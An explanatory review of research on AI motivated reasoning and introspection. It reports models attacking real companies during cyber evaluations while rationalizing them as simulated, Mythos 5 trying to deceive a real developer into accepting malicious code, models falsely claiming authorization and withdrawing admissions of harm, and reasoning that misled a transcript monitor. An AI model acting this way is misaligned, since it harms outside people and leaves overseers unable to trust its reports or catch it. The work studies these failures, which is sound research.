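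The LessWrong forum post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* argued that the models had been rationalizing. In September, Anthropic published its own finding of biased reasoning, based on experiments on the transcripts.

### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic took the system outputs that Mythos 5 had received after its actions and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. Asked whether each output came from a real or a simulated system, the copies labeled 79% as real. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

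In one of the three exceptions, the model wrote that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it wrote that its plan would not be okay if the site were real, then decided that the site was probably simulated. Later, when security companies' systems reacted to its actions, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

The research model showed a smaller gap. Fresh copies labeled 66% of its evidence as real, compared with 31% in its original reasoning. Anthropic looked only at a period when this model was testing whether the internet was real, which Mythos 5 never did systematically. When Anthropic replayed that period, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake wasn't due to chance.

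The copies answered a direct question, while the original models wrote whatever came up as they worked. This difference can't explain much of the gap for Mythos 5, because even when it took a position in its reasoning, it almost always chose "simulated". But the copies also hadn't read that there was no internet access, had no task to finish, and had no earlier reasoning to stay consistent with. The comparison shows that the context changed how the models interpreted the evidence, but not which part of the context did so.

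### Did stronger evidence change what the models did?

Anthropic also used resampling, or rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the transcript. In one experiment, the researchers went back to just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the system was real or signs that it was simulated.

| What Anthropic added | Model wrote that the target might be real | Model acted outside the exercise |
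|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 11% | about 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | about 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | almost never | about 45% |

If the model had been acting because it believed the target was simulated, undermining that belief should have reduced the attacks. It didn't, which suggests that the stated belief had little effect on the model's behavior. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real site or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

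The belief did affect Mythos 5's behavior in one condition, though. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued along its original route. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan. The model discounted moderately strong evidence but not conclusive evidence, much like the committee member who favors an applicant but would drop her over a forged degree.

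The research model had stopped its attack when it recognized a real company's name. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within 10 turns only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop was lucky. Replacing the name with a fictional one reduced this to 0%. When Anthropic prefilled a statement that the target was real, the model stopped every time. It stopped 14% of the time after a neutral prefill, and never after a statement that the internet was simulated.

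Opus 4.7 had a different excuse, so different evidence affected it. Adding a record that the target was a long-established business made little difference, because the model already accepted that the company was real. It engaged with the company's system in 67% of reruns with the record and 69% without it. A notice on the system saying access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. In follow-up questions, the model said it had authorization 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

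### What Mythos 5 admitted when asked

Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. This fell to 15% within about 200 further actions, and to near zero by the time the model carried out the plan.

The audience also affected Mythos 5's answers. Given the same evidence, it acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. The model may have held back its doubts when it expected a human to read them. But a request for a private note may also suggest to the model that the questioner expects a confession.

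When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it had estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%, although the question contained no new evidence about the target.

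The research model was more forthcoming when Anthropic suggested that it had treated evidence for a simulation more leniently than evidence against one. It at least partly agreed every time, and in 28% of its answers it reversed its conclusion and said the environment was real. Some of these answers may only reflect a tendency to agree with leading questions. In another test, it said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real. It then continued in 210 of those 225, usually arguing that this target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

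### Momentum

A model's output depends on what it has already written, so a transcript full of attacks and references to a simulation makes more attacks and references likely, whether or not the model gains anything from them. Anthropic tested this by inserting a message in which the user said that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript. The rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the reminder, 45% when two did, and 40% when three did. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and also found it in the research model and Opus 4.7. It suspects that the effect contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

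The turns after the reminder came from the original run, so they showed the model carrying on as if nobody had reminded it. Those turns may have weakened the reminder more than distance alone would. The experiment also measured whether the model stopped, not how it interpreted evidence, so the link between momentum and biased reasoning is still a conjecture.

When a transcript grows too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that, a step called compaction. Mythos 5's rate of admitting possible harm fell to almost zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. A summary can evidently preserve a conclusion while omitting the doubts about it, or weaken the model's commitment to that conclusion.

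### Evidence from inside the network

Anthropic used two tools to check whether Mythos 5's activations matched what it wrote. One measures how strongly an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. It found activations linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in passages where Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

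The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes in words what the activations represent. Of 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 had descriptions indicating that it was real. Of 2,430 follow-up answers where the model had said its actions were harmless, the tool repeatedly described rationalization in 103 (4%). One description read "building a justification for continuing".

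Anthropic considers this evidence weak. The descriptions can be confabulated, and a model writing an argument for continuing is building a justification whether or not it believes the argument. For the research model, the tool found rationalization in 10 of the 210 answers where the model continued after saying it wouldn't attack a real target, and in none of the answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. If the second group was the 15 remaining answers, the same rate would produce fewer than one case on average, so finding none is little evidence that the groups differ.

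Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief, and about how much weight to give a model's account of its own reasoning.

### How the reasoning affected monitors

One of Anthropic's monitors uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behavior. Given the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed only the user's messages, Mythos 5's actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

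In Howe and Carroll's experiments, motivated reasoning increasingly fooled a small monitor but rarely a larger one. Opus 4.8 is a far more capable monitor than either but was still misled, so capability alone offers limited protection. Better arguments may not fully explain this, since the prompt also said there was no internet access. A monitor that believed this would have had the same reason as Mythos 5 to think the targets were simulated.

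Hiding the reasoning from the monitor wouldn't help in every case. The same monitor would have caught the research model, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it was causing and wrote about it. The monitor flagged nothing in that transcript's user messages, actions or results. When given Opus 4.7's reasoning, it flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack. Without access to the reasoning, a monitor might also raise more false alarms in legitimate security exercises, where the model is supposed to attack its assigned target.

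Other safeguards would have depended less on the models' explanations. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, reliably catch this behavior.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a separate incident in its own security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it tried to deceive a software developer into accepting malicious code, while referring to the people it targeted as "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake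 Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and had not told the models to avoid using it. A false statement about internet access is therefore unlikely to explain what Mythos 5 wrote in this case.

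Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated responses. They started from the summary the model would have read after a compaction, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope once about four statements had been added. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the number of runs in which it continued to three out of 25.

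The model changed its answers when told that the developer was real, and changed its behavior when told not to attack. Opus 4.7 also responded more to prohibitions than to facts about its target. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also showed a gap between answers and actions, but the gap depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

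Järviniemi and colleagues then studied the reasons that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In the most common kind, models cited a file in the developer's project showing that the developer used an AI coding assistant, as many human developers do. In another, models reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, so the developer must be part of it. This assumes its own conclusion. Mythos 5 occasionally argued that the environment was simulated because separate sources agreed with one another, although such agreement is more likely in the real world.

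Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning rather than poor reasoning in general. But the one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer was real. Someone defending a false conclusion will need more bad arguments than someone defending a true one, and a model that gives the wrong answer more often has more chances to use them. Comparing only the wrong answers from each model would be a fairer test.

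The models also didn't explain away the harm in every attack. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the models never wrote about such harm, so there was no written reasoning about it that could have been biased. Anthropic treats recklessness as a separate problem from biased reasoning, and these runs are a good reason to keep that distinction.

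METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreements to investigate both sets of incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is based solely on Anthropic's August risk report, so it is not an independent check on the transcripts.

### The search for a cause in training

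Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They couldn't test this because, as outsiders, they didn't have the training data. Anthropic had the data, and its results only partly support the idea.

A classifier searched RL episodes from five models for cases where the model recognized a constraint, argued its way around it, and then acted against it. It flagged roughly 2 to 4% of episodes. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late. The rate did not clearly rise during training for any model, which suggests that on balance the training did not reward this kind of reasoning.

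The flat rates could be misleading for two reasons. The classifier counted only cases where the model acknowledged the constraint in writing, so it would miss a model that had learned to break rules without mentioning them. An overall rate can also stay flat while the behavior increases in some tasks and decreases in others. Anthropic could test whether the arguments increased reward by comparing flagged and unflagged attempts at the same task.

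The excuse that mattered most in the incidents, that the model was in a simulation, was rare in training. Mythos 5 used it to justify reckless or dishonest behavior in about 0.025% of episodes. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer tasks, some of which were broken and had no legitimate solution. The model was right that the websites in these tasks were simulated, so it may have learned an assumption that was reasonable there but later proved false in a real environment. The behavior became less common during training in these tasks, too.

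Anthropic also put its models through 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, five times each, and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most older models did worse, at about 4.5 to 5.9, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Mythos 5 did badly on this measure for its generation, but it was not unusual among Claude models as a whole.

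The best evidence about training comes from two models that Anthropic trained from the same partly trained copy of Mythos 5. That copy scored 5.2. The model that became Mythos 5 improved to 4.1, while the other, which received more alignment training, improved to 2.8. This alignment training includes tasks with no legitimate solution, where the model earns reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5. It did so partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and partly because employees found the alternative more usable.

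Anthropic says it found no single root cause for the behavior, and reducing the behavior doesn't identify one. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorized attack in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models may have behaved better because they recognized that they were in an alignment test. They were much more likely to suspect this than Mythos 5, which mentioned it in only 2% of runs. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how to explain the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

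### Motivated reasoning, momentum or an honest mistake?

The prompt gave Mythos 5 good reason to believe at first that everything it reached was simulated. As an invented example, suppose it began with odds of 1 to 99 that it was on the real internet, and each output was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulation. If the outputs were independent, seven of them would bring the odds to 128 to 99, slightly in favor of the real internet. An honest reasoner could still believe in the simulation after the first few signs, but not after hundreds of them.

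However, the outputs weren't independent. A sufficiently detailed replica of the internet would have produced all of them, so a model that already believed in such a replica could explain each new sign without changing its mind. But such a replica would be extremely hard to build, and the model should have found it less plausible the more detailed it had to be.

The timing also doesn't fit an honest mistake. A belief taken from the prompt should be strongest at the start and weaken as contrary evidence arrives. But Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm most often near the beginning, around the time it committed to its plan, and increasingly denied it as it went on.

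Momentum fits that timing better. It also fits the research model's response to prefills, since the model followed whichever view of its environment its reasoning had just stated, "real" as readily as "simulated". But momentum doesn't explain why Mythos 5 admitted more when the question was private, because its earlier text was the same in both versions. Nor does it easily explain the research model's behavior when all the evidence showed unambiguously that its environment was real. The model read the evidence correctly and left those targets alone, then searched for simulated ones in every rerun. Momentum might keep a model attacking the same target, but this model continued the task after abandoning its original targets.

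These explanations are compatible. Under the definition used earlier, a conclusion can be favored because of something in the prompt, and a model's own earlier text is part of what it reads. Momentum may therefore be one way a conclusion comes to be favored, and pressure to finish the task may be another.

Anthropic came closest to testing that pressure when it told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then quit in every rerun within four turns of losing its original target. When restarted from the later point where it had debated whether the internet was real, it quit within 10 turns in 40% of reruns. This suggests that the lack of an acceptable way out helped to drive the attacks. The behavior of the early version of Opus 4.6 also supports this. It tried to abandon its task eight times before and during its intrusion, but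 a fault in the test software prevented it from quitting. However, Anthropic did not measure whether the research model read the evidence more fairly once it was free to quit.

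## Do models notice when their own choice is swapped?

When Anthropic asked its models why they acted as they did, it had no independent record of the true reasons. A choice blindness test avoids this problem because the experimenter knows that the person or model never made the choice it is explaining. Researchers have tried versions of the test on language models and on people doing the kind of work that helps train them.

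### Swaps in feedback work

Developers often train reward models on people's comparisons of AI responses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, hired 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of responses each. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice. The response they had actually chosen was no longer on the screen. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or let pass the other 91%.

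In 42 of the other 182 cases, their justifications drew on the response on the screen. One person praised "a clear list of steps", which only the substituted response contained. In 69 cases, the justifications drew on the response the person had actually chosen. The remaining 71 justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either response.

Only 21% of the swaps produced a clear confabulation. The people who described their real choice may have formed their reasons while choosing, then typed them without rereading the page. Wu calls this implicit detection, but it might only show that they weren't paying attention to the page. Either way, they drew on memory, which counts against the idea that people always explain a choice by looking at whatever is in front of them.

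Eleven participants objected to at least one swap. Nine others never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. As in the experiments by Grassi and colleagues, a participant's failure to object was poor evidence that they hadn't noticed.

### Could confabulation enter the reward?

Wu swapped people's choices after they had made them, which ordinary annotation software doesn't do, so the experiment does not show that existing training data contain such errors. Confabulation could still affect the reward indirectly. Earlier studies of faces and political opinions found that defending a swapped choice can shift people's later preferences, which could then affect their later comparisons. A developer who turned workers' written reasons into grading rules could also build confabulated reasons into the rules.

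To estimate the damage from wrong labels, Wu trained two small reward models on 160,800 comparisons with up to half of the labels reversed at random. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Halving the larger model's gap took about 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks as people did, fell much more slowly. The smaller model lost only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed.

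Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and an error reverses 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels that favor A becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A still wins, so the ranking is correct. But the score gap in these reward models estimates the log-odds of the preference, which fall from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. Random errors weaken the reward without favoring any particular conclusion, so they do little to train a model to rationalize.

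Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with about 20% when the same number of pairs were reversed at random. Wu expects real errors to cluster among pairs with close scores. The earlier human experiments support this for moral opinions but not for faces.

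Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, but the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of responses grew. This rise is unavoidable because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight, but it could mislead a developer who watched only the scores.

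### Telling a model that it chose the other response

In a separate experiment, Wu gave 15 language models the same kind of comparison. Each model chose a response and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot example, DeepSeek-V3 first called one response "unhelpful and repetitive", but after the false message it called the same response focused and clear.

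Wu then repeated the test with the reasons removed from the model's first turn, leaving only its choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false claims rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu presents this as the general pattern in the abstract, but the rise was statistically significant in only four of the 15 models. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six still rejected nearly every false claim.

Open pressure was far more effective. In this condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% among the 13 models that received the correct version of this message.

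Giving in to pressure is not choice blindness, because a model can do it while correctly reporting what it said before. But it makes the calm condition harder to interpret, since a model that accepts a false account of its choice may be deferring to the user, like the people who played along with Grassi's swaps.

### Rereading is not remembering

In the face experiment, the only record of the choice was false, so participants had to rely on memory to catch the swap. Wu's models had a true record because their input included their earlier answer, and even the version without reasons kept the chosen letter. The closest human equivalent would be to tell people they had chosen the other face while letting them keep a signed note of their actual choice.

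A model that rejects the false claim has therefore shown that it can find and use a line of text, which another model reading the same conversation could also do. If it accepts the claim, it has given the user's words more weight than the transcript. Wu's test can measure how reliably models check claims about themselves, but not whether they retain anything from the process of choosing.

Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when it could see that answer. This tendency disappeared when they told the model that the answer came from another model. It then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Models seem to treat an answer marked as their own as a reason to keep it, so altering the recorded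 answer should be a stronger test than contradicting it.

When a researcher replaces a word that a model wrote, some trace of the original choice remains. The model's activations from just before that word already carry information about what it was likely to write, and are the closest thing it has to a memory of what it was about to say. Replacing the word leaves these earlier activations unchanged, and the network can still draw on them later.

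### Putting a word in the model's mouth

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models use those traces. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked the model whether it had said the word intentionally or by accident. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

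Lindsey then used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations when he asked the model about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He added this pattern while the model processed the original sentence, before the prefilled answer. The model then became more likely to say it had meant to say "bread".

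Claude Opus 4.1 also made up reasons. In one transcript, it confidently gave a plausible explanation for a word it had not chosen. In the "bread" transcript, it started to explain the word, then backed away from its explanation.

Several controls support the result:

- The matching pattern reduced the model's denials more than a pattern for an unrelated word did.
- Adding the pattern only after the prefilled answer did not have a similar effect.
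- Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the pattern had not simply replaced what it read.

Lindsey's test is closer to the human experiment than Wu's, because the visible record is false and the model has to rely on something else to reject it. Lindsey could also change the model's activations separately from the record, which nobody can do with a person's memory of choosing a face. People mostly accepted the false record, while Opus 4.1 usually rejected it unless Lindsey also changed its activations.

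But the models had an easier task. The prefilled word was random, whereas a swapped face was one the person had just considered choosing, and Lindsey's question raised the possibility of an accident. The experiment also doesn't prove that the model retrieved a stored intention. It may have recomputed what it would have said from altered activations that made "bread" seem like a natural response to the sentence. Lindsey treats these explanations as two ends of a spectrum.

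### When the inserted answer is plausible

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested more natural substitutions in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models to choose between everyday options, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text in the model's turn arguing for the other option, and measured whether the model returned to its usual preference and whether it recognized the insertion when asked.

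Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the type, and never flagged text the researchers had not changed. In many cases it did only one of the two things.

| What the researchers inserted | Opus 4.5 flagged the text but followed it | Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but said the text was its own |
|---|---|---|
| The start of its answer | 28% | 12% |
| Its reasoning | 11% | 25% |
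| A complete earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

The last row is closest to choice blindness. The conversation shows the model choosing blockbuster games, and the user then asks for a final answer. In 28% of cases, the model went back to indie games but still claimed the earlier answer. This resembles the people in Wu's study who described their real choice without mentioning the swap. But the model can do this without remembering anything, because it has a stable preference that it can express again.

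Models sometimes relied on superficial clues to detect inserted reasoning. Anthropic's models detected it much more often when another model had rephrased it, but rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. In one set of transcripts, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by mistake.

Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were also more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. This may be motivated reasoning, with the models taking credit for success, but a model that usually succeeds would also have reason to guess that a successful attempt was its own.

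Models rarely mentioned a change unprompted. In a separate test of 14 models, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 spontaneously said they hadn't written the inserted turns when asked to continue a conversation. But with the most explicit prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. As with people, a model's failure to mention a change is therefore poor evidence that it can't detect one.

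These findings also make the results of the prefill experiments in Anthropic's incident investigation harder to interpret. A model that recognizes that a statement was inserted may react to the insertion as well as to the content. Anthropic's neutral prefill helps control for this, but one inserted statement may still have sounded less like the model than another.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models by replacing every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies mentioned that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% said that it had been substituted. Replies instead attributed the word to a typo, a mistake in the user's question, or the model's own joke, as when Gemma 3 27B wrote, "I was trying to be playful".

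All 19 models became less certain about what to write next after a substitution. This doesn't require self-knowledge, since an out-of-place word like "scarf" would make a text harder to continue no matter who wrote it. The models' invented explanations are also reasonable guesses, because typos are far more common than software that rewrites an answer in progress. Like Claude's account of how it adds numbers, these explanations aren't evidence of a motive.

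### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

In another of his experiments, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting one. It also often described what the thought felt like, but Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulated.

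In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this with 821 concepts in two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer where they injected the concept, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. When it named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time.

Correct names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the concept much less at many layers. This suggests that the model often names the right concept because the ongoing injection makes that word more likely in its output. Lederman and Mahowald compare this pattern to Nisbett and Wilson's theory, in that the model picks up a real signal that something is unusual and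 then invents an account of what it was.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, came closer to testing memory. They injected a concept while a model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking the model about it. By default, the injection raised the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would answer "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how earlier activations can influence later ones, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

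Readings from the later layers showed a strong signal of the change that faded just before the output. A model can therefore deny a change while its activations carry information about it, much as people's pupils widened after swaps they did not mention. But the answers depended heavily on the prompt, and the same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. The researchers don't claim that the model monitors its own states.

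### Self-knowledge or disruption?

An injection disturbs the network, so a "yes" may reflect the disturbance rather than knowledge of it. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* tested this on 14 open models and found that injections tend to push any confident answer, "yes" or "no", toward its opposite. On average, they moved answers about injected thoughts no more than answers to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", though individual models differed widely in both directions. Models were also no more inclined to report a thought about oceans when the injected concept was oceans than when it was unrelated.

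Lindsey had checked unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. But counting answers can hide a large shift, according to the post. To use invented numbers, suppose an injection adds 4 to the log-odds of "yes". If the log-odds start at −2, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 88%. If they start at −10, it rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, and the model still almost always answers "no".

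Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, also concluded that such shifts can fully explain apparent success on yes-or-no questions. But when they disturbed one of ten sentences, Llama 3.1 8B could identify which one far more often than chance, provided the disturbance was in an early layer. A general push toward "yes" can't explain that result.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a different problem. In some trials they left the model's activations unchanged and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had seemed to detect concepts injected into their activations often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers added a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection. The models may have detected only that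 something was odd.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They found components that respond to disturbances in many directions and switch off other components that produce a default "no". The model made no false reports under several wordings of the question but made some under others. These results count against the idea that injections merely push the model toward "yes". They don't resolve Singh and colleagues' objection, because a mechanism that responds to many kinds of disturbance could be a general detector of oddity.

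The disruption objection is weaker against Lindsey's prefill experiment. A general disturbance should not make a model more likely to claim "bread" in particular as its own choice, yet injecting the matching pattern had more effect than injecting an unrelated one. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the change in the model's answer must have come from its activations. This is good evidence that Claude's account of a choice can depend on what it computed before the choice appeared. It doesn't show that the model represents those computations as its own, which Singh and colleagues would require for introspection in the strong sense.

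## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

Lindsey's experiment suggests that a model's activations can represent a word before the model writes it. They might also represent the answer to a question before the model writes any reasoning. This matters because post-hoc rationalization requires a conclusion that was fixed before the reasons for it. In 2026, several teams studied when a model's answer forms and found that it often forms early, but early timing alone is weak evidence of rationalization.

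### Three ways to find when an answer forms

Researchers train a **probe** on many responses to predict the final answer from the model's activations, then apply it to the beginning or middle of new responses. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it.

In **forced answering**, the researcher cuts the model's reasoning off after some sentence, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and lets the model complete it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues used an early version of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated it after every sentence of the reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of questions, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. When the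 task was to choose a tool, the answer almost never changed. However, on multiple-choice and math questions, the model switched briefly to another answer and back about three times per response, so a single forced answer can be misleading.

**Tracking the answer's probability** uses the same cuts but records how likely the model is to give the answer at each one. This can distinguish a gradual rise in probability from a sudden jump, even if the model's top choice stays the same.

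### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and forced answering on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared the results with those of a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had indicated a final answer. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems.

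On MMLU, probes and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative" because the written deliberation continues without showing how confident the model already is. On GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. The table shows the average difference between the rates at which the monitor's accuracy and the other method's accuracy rose, where 0 means they rose at the same rate.

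| Model and questions | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answering vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The figures for easy and hard questions differ sharply for DeepSeek-R1 but much less for GPT-OSS, whose figures for hard questions are more than half those for easy ones.

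In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. On an MMLU question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was confident immediately, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that suited Python 2. The model then wrote about the difference between the versions, and both its reasoning and the probe's reading changed.

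The researchers also counted the steps where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These steps were less than half as common in responses where the probe was confident throughout, which suggests they are not mainly for show.

Boppana and colleagues offer an innocent explanation for performative reasoning. Training rewards these models mainly for correct answers, so it does little to make them say when they have reached one. The researchers add that this explanation accounts less well for post-hoc rationalization.

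### A sharp transition

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked probabilities in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on math, logic and science problems. They excluded responses where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the study can't show how often an answer is settled from the start, but it can show what happens when reasoning is needed.

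A model's confidence in its answer usually rose sharply after a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's responses to one set of math problems, the largest such rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the "commitment boundary". Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Unlike Boppana and colleagues, they found that when the boundary came depended more on the model than on the task.

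To test whether the later text mattered, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition math problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they instead changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95% of runs, but this fell to 72% when they changed half of them. The later text usually made no difference as originally written, but the model still processed it, and errors in it could change the answer.

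Using a probe to locate the boundary and stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55%, though accuracy could fall as more was cut. With gpt-oss-20b on the main math problems, one setting cut 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the model's accuracy, while a more cautious one cut 26% and kept 98%.

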